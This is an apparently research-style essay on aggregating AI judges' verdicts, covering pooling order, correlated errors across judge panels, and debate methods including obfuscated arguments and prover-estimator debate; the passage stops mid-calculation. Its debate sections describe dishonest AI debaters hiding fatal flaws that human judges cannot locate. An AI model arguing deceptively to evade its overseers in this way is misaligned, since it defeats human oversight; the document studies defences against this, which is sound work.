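Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the graph for future use. It took significantly less effort than reading the twelve chains, but the difference in time narrowly missed statistical significance. The results show that the graph made the reasoning easier to follow, but not whether it helped people catch mistakes, because students weren't asked whether the answers were right.

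One of the tax questions asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a rule that covers "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Eight of the twelve chains wrongly said no, and both majority voting and Reasoning Consensus gave that answer. Unlike the vote count, the graph shows that the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about one step, because the majority treated Alice, rather than Bob, as the taxpayer. A reviewer could settle that disagreement by rereading the question.

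A solution from a model like AggLM may be more accurate than a vote, but it doesn't show how many participants support each step, so a reviewer would have to check the original solutions. The designer could use such a model to choose the answer and build a graph only when the participants' votes are close or the stakes justify a human review. This would avoid most of the computation that graphs require, since Reasoning Consensus rarely changed the answer when the vote was clear.

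## Panels of AI judges and the errors they share

Designers most often have to choose between the two orders when they use AI models as judges. They write a list of criteria and ask a panel of models whether an answer meets each one. Pool-first combines the judges' verdicts on each criterion before adding up the score, while assemble-first adds up each judge's score and then pools the totals.

### Three judges and four criteria

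Suppose three judges mark a chatbot's reply to a medical question, giving 1 for each criterion that the reply meets and 0 otherwise.

| | Safe | Accurate | Complete | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With plain averaging, both orders give 2.33 out of 4, because each adds up the seven 1s and divides by three. Under other rules, the two orders can give different results.

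| Rule | Pool-first | Assemble-first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Majority vote on each criterion, or median of the totals | 3 | 2 |
| Mean, but an unsafe reply scores zero | 2.33 | 2 |
| Pass mark of 3, with votes | Pass | Fail |

If the judges vote on each criterion, they accept the first three by two to one, and the reply passes with a total of 3. If each judge instead applies the pass mark to its own total and the majority decides, the reply fails, because only judge 1's total reaches 3.

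The third rule makes safety mandatory. Under pool-first, the majority calls the reply safe, so the rule has no effect. Under assemble-first, judge 3's total drops to zero, and the mean drops to 2. If judge 2 had also called the reply unsafe, pool-first would give zero, but judge 1's total would keep the assemble-first mean at 1.33. Averaging the totals therefore turns a mandatory criterion into a partial penalty. To keep the criterion mandatory, a designer can settle it for the whole panel before scoring anything else, or take the median of the totals, which is zero whenever most judges reject the criterion.

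Mandatory criteria also magnify mistakes. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judges to check sets of four sentences that should range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. A set fails if any sentence is in the wrong category. The best judge was right about only 57% of the sentences in the hardest category, "somewhat implausible", so it can have been right about all four sentences in at most 57% of sets.

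Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found a similar problem when a judge checked broad headings first and looked at the criteria under a heading only if it suspected a fault there. If the judge wrongly cleared a heading, it missed every fault under it. In all six tests, the judge was worse at finding planted faults this way than when it checked every criterion, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

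### How benchmarks combine their judges

Microsoft's benchmark for questions about office documents uses the pool-first method. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 expert-level questions with 5,414 assertions that good answers should contain, or about 45 per question. Three judges mark each assertion, and the majority decides whether it passes. A system's score is the share of assertions that pass.

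The judges differ mainly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of assertions, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Gemini rejected nearly everything that Claude rejected, plus another 22% of all assertions.

The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each judge was outvoted. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of assertions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 14.0%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude on 11.1%. When the three judges split, one disagrees with both others, so GPT-5.4 was alone on (14.0 + 11.1 − 22.0) / 2, or about 1.6%, of assertions.

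The panel's overall pass rate must then be within 1.6 points of GPT-5.4's 53.6%, the median of the three judges' pass rates. Across the benchmark, voting on each assertion gives almost the same result as taking the median of the judges' totals, although the gap could be larger on single questions. Shaik and colleagues argue for keeping all three judges because no two of them settle every assertion. GPT-5.4 alone would have come very close to the panel's verdicts, but nobody could have known beforehand that its pass rate would be the median.

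*DLawBench* instead takes the median of the judges' finished scores. One of its measures is the share of a case's facts that a legal memo resolves. A fact counts only if the memo mentions it and treats it correctly. Pool-first would be awkward for this measure because a judge that thinks the memo omits a fact gives no verdict on whether the memo treats it correctly. The designer would have to decide whether to count the missing verdict as a no.

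The benchmark's creators compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two differed by an average of 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the measure. For the two measures that need the most professional judgment, switching between them would have moved about half of the scores by more than 0.05. The top two models on the leaderboard are 0.016 apart on legal reasoning, so the choice could affect which ranks first, but shifts in single consultations may cancel out over hundreds of cases. This comparison changes the pooling rule but keeps the order of the steps the same.

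Once the criteria and the marks are fixed, the rule for combining the marks into a score seems to matter little. Qian and colleagues tested four such rules on the same marks. Some weighted each criterion directly, and others passed weights down through a tree of headings. With one judge, the four rules gave the better of two answers the higher score 72.2% to 73.2% of the time, and with another, 71.3% to 73.3%. This supports using simple weights, but the experiment did not pool several judges, so it did not test whether to pool their marks before or after combining them into a score.

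### How many votes a panel is worth

Pooling helps because mistakes cancel out, but mistakes that judges share do not. Suppose N judges' errors each have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. This is the between-model correlation. The sum of the errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

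An average of n independent votes would have a variance of σ² / n. The panel is therefore worth

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven companies. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges.

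All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for judges with independent errors.

Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so a judge may have had good reasons to disagree with most people. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

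Using models from different companies helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Other studies have found similar limits. Ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 votes when choosing the better of two answers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) collected 16 votes from each of three judge setups that predicted which version of a product would do better in a test with users. Each set of 16 was worth only 1.9 to 2.6 votes.

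Copies of one model can have correlated errors even if they never see each other's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a formula for this case:

r = variance of the model's accuracy across questions / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the model's average accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, then p is 0.7 and the correlation r is 0.04 / 0.21, or about 0.19. The correlation arises because the same questions are hard for every copy. On questions with two possible answers, voting can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), however many copies vote. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.9, this limit is 4.2 percentage points.

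The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model to calculate that accuracy. The model assumes each question has its own chance of being judged correctly, and these chances follow a beta distribution whose spread depends on r. For judges with an accuracy of 0.7, the model gives these results.

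| | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 70% | 72% | 74% |

Shared errors remove most of the advantage that pool-first had in the calculations for independent voters. Suppose the verdicts on five criteria must all be correct, and errors on different criteria are independent. A single judge gets all five right 17% of the time. Nine judges who vote on each criterion do so 59% of the time if they are independent, but only 22% of the time if the between-model correlation is 0.39.

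### Panels that lose to their best member

A panel can do worse than its best judge because the weaker judges can outvote it. Kohli tested the nine judges on three collections of sentence pairs or short stories, and on a benchmark where they picked the better of two answers.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, from MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
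| Sentence pairs, from SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

This comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing each group's best model on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. Its models answered questions instead of judging answers. Across ten benchmarks, the chosen model was right 84.7% of the time, the group's most common answer 78.1%, and the average member 65.5%. A designer with enough labelled questions to find the best judge may therefore do better using it alone. Without labels, a panel reasonably protects against picking a poor judge.

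Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning, would make different mistakes from language models. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Because of these shared errors, combining the two kinds of judge helped little. When Jev decided the cases it was confident about and a language model decided the rest, the pair beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even though Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to set the confidence cut-off.

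Mixing judges from different developers may still help. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested every panel of three from a group of five judges on 243 samples of AI agents' behaviour. The two most accurate panels both combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The panel of three it adopted was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for all five judges together. With so few samples, the small differences between panels are uncertain, but the result agrees with Kohli's finding that a few judges provide most of the benefit.

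### How strictness affects the order

Correlation between models limits the gain from pooling, whether the panel pools subanswers or final answers. If three judges give identical marks, pooling adds nothing and both methods give the same result. Correlation within a model, such as when one judge is generally strict, affects how much the two methods' results differ.

The scoring rules determine how differences in judges' strictness affect the gap between pooling scores on each criterion and pooling final scores. If the designer multiplies scores and averages across judges, differences in general strictness widen the gap, which for two criteria equals the covariance of the judges' marks. If the designer takes the judges' vote on each criterion and the median of their totals, consistent strictness closes the gap, because the same judge is in the middle on every criterion and in the totals. Something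 close to this happened in the Office Comprehension Benchmark.

In the medical example, a single verdict can make the two orders give different results. Judge 3 is the strictest overall but accepts "complete", which judge 2 rejects. If judge 3 had rejected it too, each judge would have been at least as strict as the one above on every criterion, and all four rules in the table would have given the same result in both orders.

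Strictness shared by all the judges is a different problem. On six of the seven sets of graded marks that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, Jev and every language model gave lower marks on average than human raters. Neither order of pooling can remove this shared error, which can lower every total and cause answers to miss a pass mark that the designer chose with human marks in mind.

### Measuring both correlations

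To estimate between-model correlation, a designer needs a sample of answers with correct marks. Each verdict becomes a 1 if the judge was wrong and a 0 if it was right. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share b of the verdicts, the correlation between their errors is

r = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 verdicts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 90. If both are actually wrong on 174, then r = (0.174 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.4. The designer averages r over all pairs of judges and uses the result in the formula to estimate the effective number of votes. Kohli found that this estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

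Agreement between judges can be a warning sign of shared errors, but it can't replace this calculation, because judges also agree when they are right. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the real outcomes.

The within-model correlation that makes the two orders differ can be estimated without correct marks. For each answer, the designer subtracts the panel's average mark on each criterion from every judge's mark. In the medical example, judge 1 is above the panel average by 0.42 per criterion, while judges 2 and 3 are below it by 0.08 and 0.33. A judge's average difference over many answers measures that judge's general strictness. Any correlation between criteria that remains after subtracting this average shows that the judge also marks particular answers up or down on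 all criteria together.

A quicker check uses the judges' totals:

variance of the totals = sum of the criteria's variances + 2 × sum of their covariances

In the example, the totals of 4, 2 and 1 have a variance of 1.56, while the variances of the four criteria add up to 0.89. The totals vary more because the judges' marks on different criteria tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.25. One answer is far too few to judge a panel by, so the designer should average these figures over a few hundred answers. Positive and negative covariances can also cancel, so it helps to check each pair of criteria separately.

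A strong correlation doesn't show that a judge is accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently items vary together. The paper recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects each criterion. One judge accepted 10.4% of elements absent from an answer but rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of its 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might help more than adding another judge.

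### Weighting judges by reliability

The designer can give better judges' marks more weight. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) does this without human labels. It treats each answer's true quality as unknown and estimates each judge's leniency (how good an answer must be to get each mark) and reliability (how sharply the judge's marks rise as quality rises). Strictness alone doesn't reduce a judge's weight, because a strict judge can be highly reliable, but a judge that marks at random gets almost no weight.

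AGORA makes these estimates separately for each criterion and also estimates how strongly the criteria are correlated, so that marks for coherence, for example, can inform the estimate of relevance. Ahn tested it on 100 random panels of five judges and measured the correlation between the pooled scores and human ratings. The comparison included Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates how often each judge gives each mark at each level of true quality.

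| Pooling rule | 50 summaries | 1,600 summaries | 50 dialogue replies | 360 dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Median | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.683 | 0.669 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 |

The gains over the mean are consistent but small. On the 50 summaries, correcting for leniency alone gave 0.527, adding the reliability weights raised this to 0.540, and using the links between criteria brought it to 0.545.

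Kohli found even less benefit from weighting. On the first set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 72.0% without weights, 72.2% with weights based on the judges' known accuracy, and 70.7% with Dawid–Skene. One likely reason is that the nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%. Ahn proves that the advantage over the mean grows as judges differ more in reliability.

Weighting also can't correct mistakes that most judges share. AGORA assumes that judges err independently once an answer's quality is known, and Ahn acknowledges that AGORA's scores inherit any bias common to the whole panel. If a judge likes one answer and marks it up on every criterion, AGORA may also treat the matching marks as evidence that the qualities those criteria measure are correlated.

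If each judge has the same weight on every criterion and the score is a fixed weighted sum, pooling the judges' marks on each criterion gives the same result as pooling their totals. But if one judge is reliable on accuracy and another on clarity, the designer has to weight the judges' marks before adding them up, because each judge's total mixes marks that deserve a high weight with marks that deserve a low one.

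## Disputed subquestions, debate and factored cognition

Pool-first and assemble-first both settle disagreements by counting votes. A designer can instead find the subquestion the participants disagree on and examine it. In the medical-trial example, models 2 and 3 reject the claim for different reasons, and a vote doesn't show whether either reason is sound. Rereading the trial's results may settle B, the size of the effect. If B is false, the claim fails and nobody has to examine A. If B is true, the answer depends on A alone.

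Examining a subquestion costs more than counting votes on it, so the designer needs to know which votes are likely to be wrong.

### Close votes

Suppose a claim has ten parts, all true, and five models each wrongly reject two of them. If no two models reject the same part, each part has four votes for and one against. Under pool-first, the majority accepts all ten parts, so the group correctly accepts the claim. Under assemble-first, all five models wrongly reject the claim.

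Pooling subanswers is more fragile than pooling final answers when one of five models is wrong about everything. Whenever the other four split evenly on a subquestion, the unreliable model casts the deciding vote and the pooled subanswer is wrong.

| | A | B | Claim (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | yes | no | no |
| Models 3 and 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 5 (always wrong) | no | yes | no |
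| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Pool-first accepts the false claim because model 5's vote decides the outcome on B. Assemble-first rejects the claim, but partly by luck, since model 5 votes against it only because that model is wrong about A.

None of the ten votes in the first example was close, but B passed by a single vote. A designer could therefore count votes first and examine only the subquestions decided by a single vote. The next table shows how often a group of five accepts a claim with ten true parts, assuming that the ordinary models are right 90% of the time and err independently, and that the examiner always finds the right answer.

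| | Five ordinary models | Four ordinary models and one that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-first | 23% | 13% |
| Pool-first | 92% | 58% |
| Pool-first, with close votes examined | 99.5% | 96% |
| Average number of parts to examine | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Real examiners make mistakes. A three-to-two majority of ordinary models is only as reliable as a single model, so an examiner with 90% accuracy would add nothing. The examiner has to be more reliable than one more voter, for example by looking up new evidence, as the best supervisor in the AIA Forecaster experiment did. Examining only close votes also misses mistakes that most of the models share, and AI judges have many mistakes in common.

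### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to examine disagreements too large for a human to check in full. Two AI debaters give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose the question is how many primes are below a million. One debater, Alice, gives a count for the whole range and another for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. The other debater, Bob, says which half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has only done some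 addition and one test, but the result is evidence about the whole count because Bob chose the path most likely to expose an error.

This works best when every part of an argument must be true, because one false part then refutes the whole argument. Many claims rest on several pieces of weak evidence. For those, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side claimed too much confidence in it.

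The first test in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that could identify 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing six pixels in total, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. A debater that can change its answer is harder to catch, which is a reason to record every participant's subanswers before a dispute begins.

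Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If the judges all watch the same debate, they all answer the single question of who won, so the designer doesn't have to choose whether to pool or assemble first. If each judge watches a separate debate, the debates may end at different claims, so the designer can pool only the judges' verdicts on the whole question, as in assemble-first. To pool verdicts on a subquestion, the designer has to choose that subquestion in advance and hold every debate about it.

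### Human and AI judges

The benefit of debate depends on the judge. In the October 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. People chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They started below 50% partly because about half of them held a mistaken belief about the general topic. Questioning a single AI expert that argued for an assigned answer didn't help.

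Five commercial models judged similar debates without assigned beliefs. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The models had much less room to improve than the people did, and all five are weaker than today's best models, so the result is weak evidence about stronger AI judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises earlier tests with language models, which also gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Kenton and colleagues found no consistent benefit over answering directly when the debaters and judges had the same information. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the debaters were better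 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Voting worked well for the human judges. Groups that voted went from 43% correct before the debate to 63% after it, and groups that weighted votes by confidence went from 46% to 65%. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

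When these copies of one model judged a debate and discussed it without having to agree, those in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. With three different models as judges, the minority gave up right answers 19% of the time and wrong ones 26%. A designer who lets models discuss a disputed subquestion should therefore use different models and keep a record of their first votes. Each debate concerned a single claim, so these results don't compare pooling subanswers with pooling final answers.

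Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared voting, consensus and a separate AI judge on whole questions, using copies of Llama 3 in different roles. With the smaller version of the model, consensus did somewhat better than voting on three tests of knowledge, but voting did much better on questions about a passage of text, scoring 56.7 against 43.6 for consensus. Consensus was better at recognising that a passage didn't contain the answer, because a tempting wrong answer got through only if several models in a row accepted it.

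With the larger version, a single copy that reasoned step by step beat the average result of all three approaches on five of the seven tests. Kaesberg also found that having every model draft its own answer before the discussion raised average accuracy on one set of reasoning questions from 58.3% to 62.8%.

### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

An AI system can also look for the disputed step. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which splits several models' solutions into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Solutions share a path until they disagree, where the path forks. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with better support. The system follows that branch to the next fork and eventually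 to an answer.

In one arithmetic problem about pizza, most of the models agreed on a wrong answer. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another because it counted Kate, whom the problem didn't include, which left the correct minority solution. Both mistakes are easy to miss in a long solution, but they are clear at the step where the branches diverge.

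Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on the final answers. A judge that read the complete solutions did no better than the vote, and it used 1,762 tokens per question compared with AgentAuditor's 973. The vote needs almost no extra computation.

The gain came from questions on which the majority was wrong but some model was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the auditor chose the right answer to 65% of these questions and overturned 2.7% of the right majority answers. Auditing therefore increases the number of right answers unless questions with a right majority outnumber those with a right minority by more than 24 to one.

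The advantage shrinks as models improve. With Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest model tested, it was only 0.4 to 0.7 points on the same problems. Yang and colleagues tested only small open models, and they trained the auditor specifically not to prefer popular branches. An auditor can also discard the right solution at an early fork, and results got worse when it couldn't keep several branches open. If every model makes the same mistake, the auditor has no fork to examine.

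### Judging one step at a time

AgentAuditor looks only at forks, but the research organisation Ought had people judge every step of an argument separately. Ought's research on factored cognition first had people split up whole tasks, then switched to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

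The judges never saw the review, and each saw one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The main analysis covers 49 arguments with about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step.

Ought used the pool-first method. For each step, it took a chosen percentile of the estimates, such as the median, and accepted the step if that number was above a threshold. It accepted the main claim only if every step passed. It couldn't use the assemble-first method because no judge was meant to see a whole argument.

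The results depended heavily on the pooling rule.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| 50th (median) | 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so the method would probably do worse on new arguments than the modest success in the first row suggests.

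The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so that rule rejects a step if even one judge thinks it very unlikely. It is nearly a unanimity rule, and with unanimity the order of pooling wouldn't matter even if every judge had covered the whole argument. The rule worked best here because most judges were too trusting, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. But the rule also makes a step easier to reject when more people judge it, and the number of judges varied.

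Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", but elsewhere the review mentioned that one was a college graduate. A judge who saw only the quotes had little chance of noticing this, and more judges with the same quotes wouldn't have helped.

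### Flaws that nobody can locate

A harder problem appears when everyone knows that an argument is wrong but nobody can find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes human debates, mainly about physics questions with surprising answers, in which dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with a fatal error that their opponents couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

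They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime. They divide the possible values of its smaller factor into, say, 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one, and a judge who picks a range at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

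Pool-first fails on this list. Five honest models asked about any one range would each say, with 99.9% confidence, that it contains no factor. Every vote would be unanimous, and the system would wrongly conclude that the number is prime. Assemble-first would make the same mistake if the designer calculated each model's final answer from its subanswers. More votes wouldn't help, because all the models lack the same information, and there would be no close vote or fork to examine.

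Asking each model directly whether the number is prime would reveal the conflict. But a conflict doesn't show which side is right, because a dishonest or mistaken model can also object to a sound argument by insisting that it must have a flaw somewhere. If both arguments are long, the judge sees much the same thing whether the objection is right or wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with primes would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they could always construct obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones. Two unfinished honest arguments already contained around 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement on any single claim that the judge could settle was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being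 true, there is a 74% chance that all of them are true, but that falls to 29% if each has a 96% chance. A few votes on each claim can't measure such small differences.

Writing out and checking every step would solve the problem, but it is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own calculation may be short while the version a human can check is far too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would fail only if it had many flaws.

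### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgment settles the last round. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

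A dishonest prover can't win much by hiding a flaw if it doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose it offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, the next estimate is off by only one point.

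The estimator also assigns a probability to every combination of answers. It can therefore put each subclaim at 90% and the chance that all ten are true at zero. A designer who used pool-first and multiplied the ten probabilities would put that chance at 35%, because multiplying assumes that the subclaims are independent.

In the first of their two main results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low while using not much more computation than the prover, even if the prover hides its flaws. But the bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

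The second result is that an honest prover can win, but only under the assumptions that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. Overturning that majority means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If instead all ten parts of a claim must hold, and all are true, ρ is 10. A 1% chance of error in each part can then mean a 10% chance of error in the conclusion, if no two errors happen together. No other way of combining ten parts is less stable. The reward the theorem guarantees an honest prover also shrinks quickly as ρ grows. In an argument five levels deep, it is about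 1/4,000 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10.

If a true argument is unstable, the prover may be unable to win with it, so the method can reject true claims. Its protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects both.

The guarantees are mathematical, and it is not yet known whether most practical questions have stable arguments. A designer can make a claim more stable by supporting it with several separate pieces of evidence, so that it still holds if any one of them fails. If a claim instead depends on every item in a long list, a single failure undermines it, whether the system votes on the items or debates them.

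## Comparing the orders on recorded subanswers

A designer can test which order works better for a kind of task by trying both on tasks with known answers. If the assembly rule is mechanical, the test needs only one set of model calls, because the two orders differ only in the arithmetic done afterward.

### What to record

Every participant should answer every subquestion and, in a separate call, the whole question. The designer saves each answer with its prompt, any stated probability, and the tokens and time it took. Software then computes the result for each order from the same subanswers, so random variation in the models' answers can't favour one order.

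Neither calculation uses the systems' direct answers to the whole question, but they provide a baseline. If a vote on them beats both orders, the designer should question the decomposition before deciding when to pool.

If a model assembles the subanswers, the test needs further calls. For each task, pool-first needs one call and assemble-first needs one per participant, so a fair comparison should also sample pool-first's final judgment several times. When each step in a chain starts from the previous result, each order needs a separate run.

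A full record also exposes mistakes in the test. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) audited systems that answer questions about long videos. Some runs that should have given the model a transcript gave it no text, which undermined one of the audit's first results. Lin published the prediction for every question, with scripts that recompute every statistic without calling a model.

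### Fixing the rules first

The designer should divide the tasks into two sets, keeping related tasks, such as several questions about one document, in the same set. The first set is for choosing the pooling rule, weights, pass marks and limits on extreme probabilities. Each order should get its own best settings, since a simple majority can handicap assemble-first in a large group. The designer then fixes these choices and scores both orders once on the second set.

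Lin's results show that the first set can mislead. One method led a simple baseline by 6.5 percentage points on the 200 questions used during development, but by only 1.7 points on the full 900. Small sample size was part of the problem. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the 900 questions, 35.8% of the sets reversed the direction of the full result. The second set therefore has to be large as well as new.

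### McNemar's test

A task adds the same amount to each score if both orders get it right or both get it wrong, so only tasks that exactly one order gets right help to show which is more accurate. When the final answer is yes or no, those are all the tasks on which the orders disagree. When more answers are possible, the orders can also disagree because they are wrong in different ways, and those tasks don't help to compare their accuracy.

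Software doesn't need the right answers to find the tasks on which the two orders disagree, so the designer has to label only those tasks to compare the orders. This can save a lot of labelling. Estimating overall accuracy still requires labels for a random sample of the other tasks.

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, treats each informative task as a coin toss. Suppose only pool-first is right on b tasks and only assemble-first is right on c. If the orders are equally accurate, b and c should be similar, and

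z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Reasoning Consensus provides real counts, although it mixes the two orders. In 4,857 question runs, three for each question, Parulekar and colleagues found that pooling the steps corrected 110 of the majority vote's answers and spoiled 91, which gives

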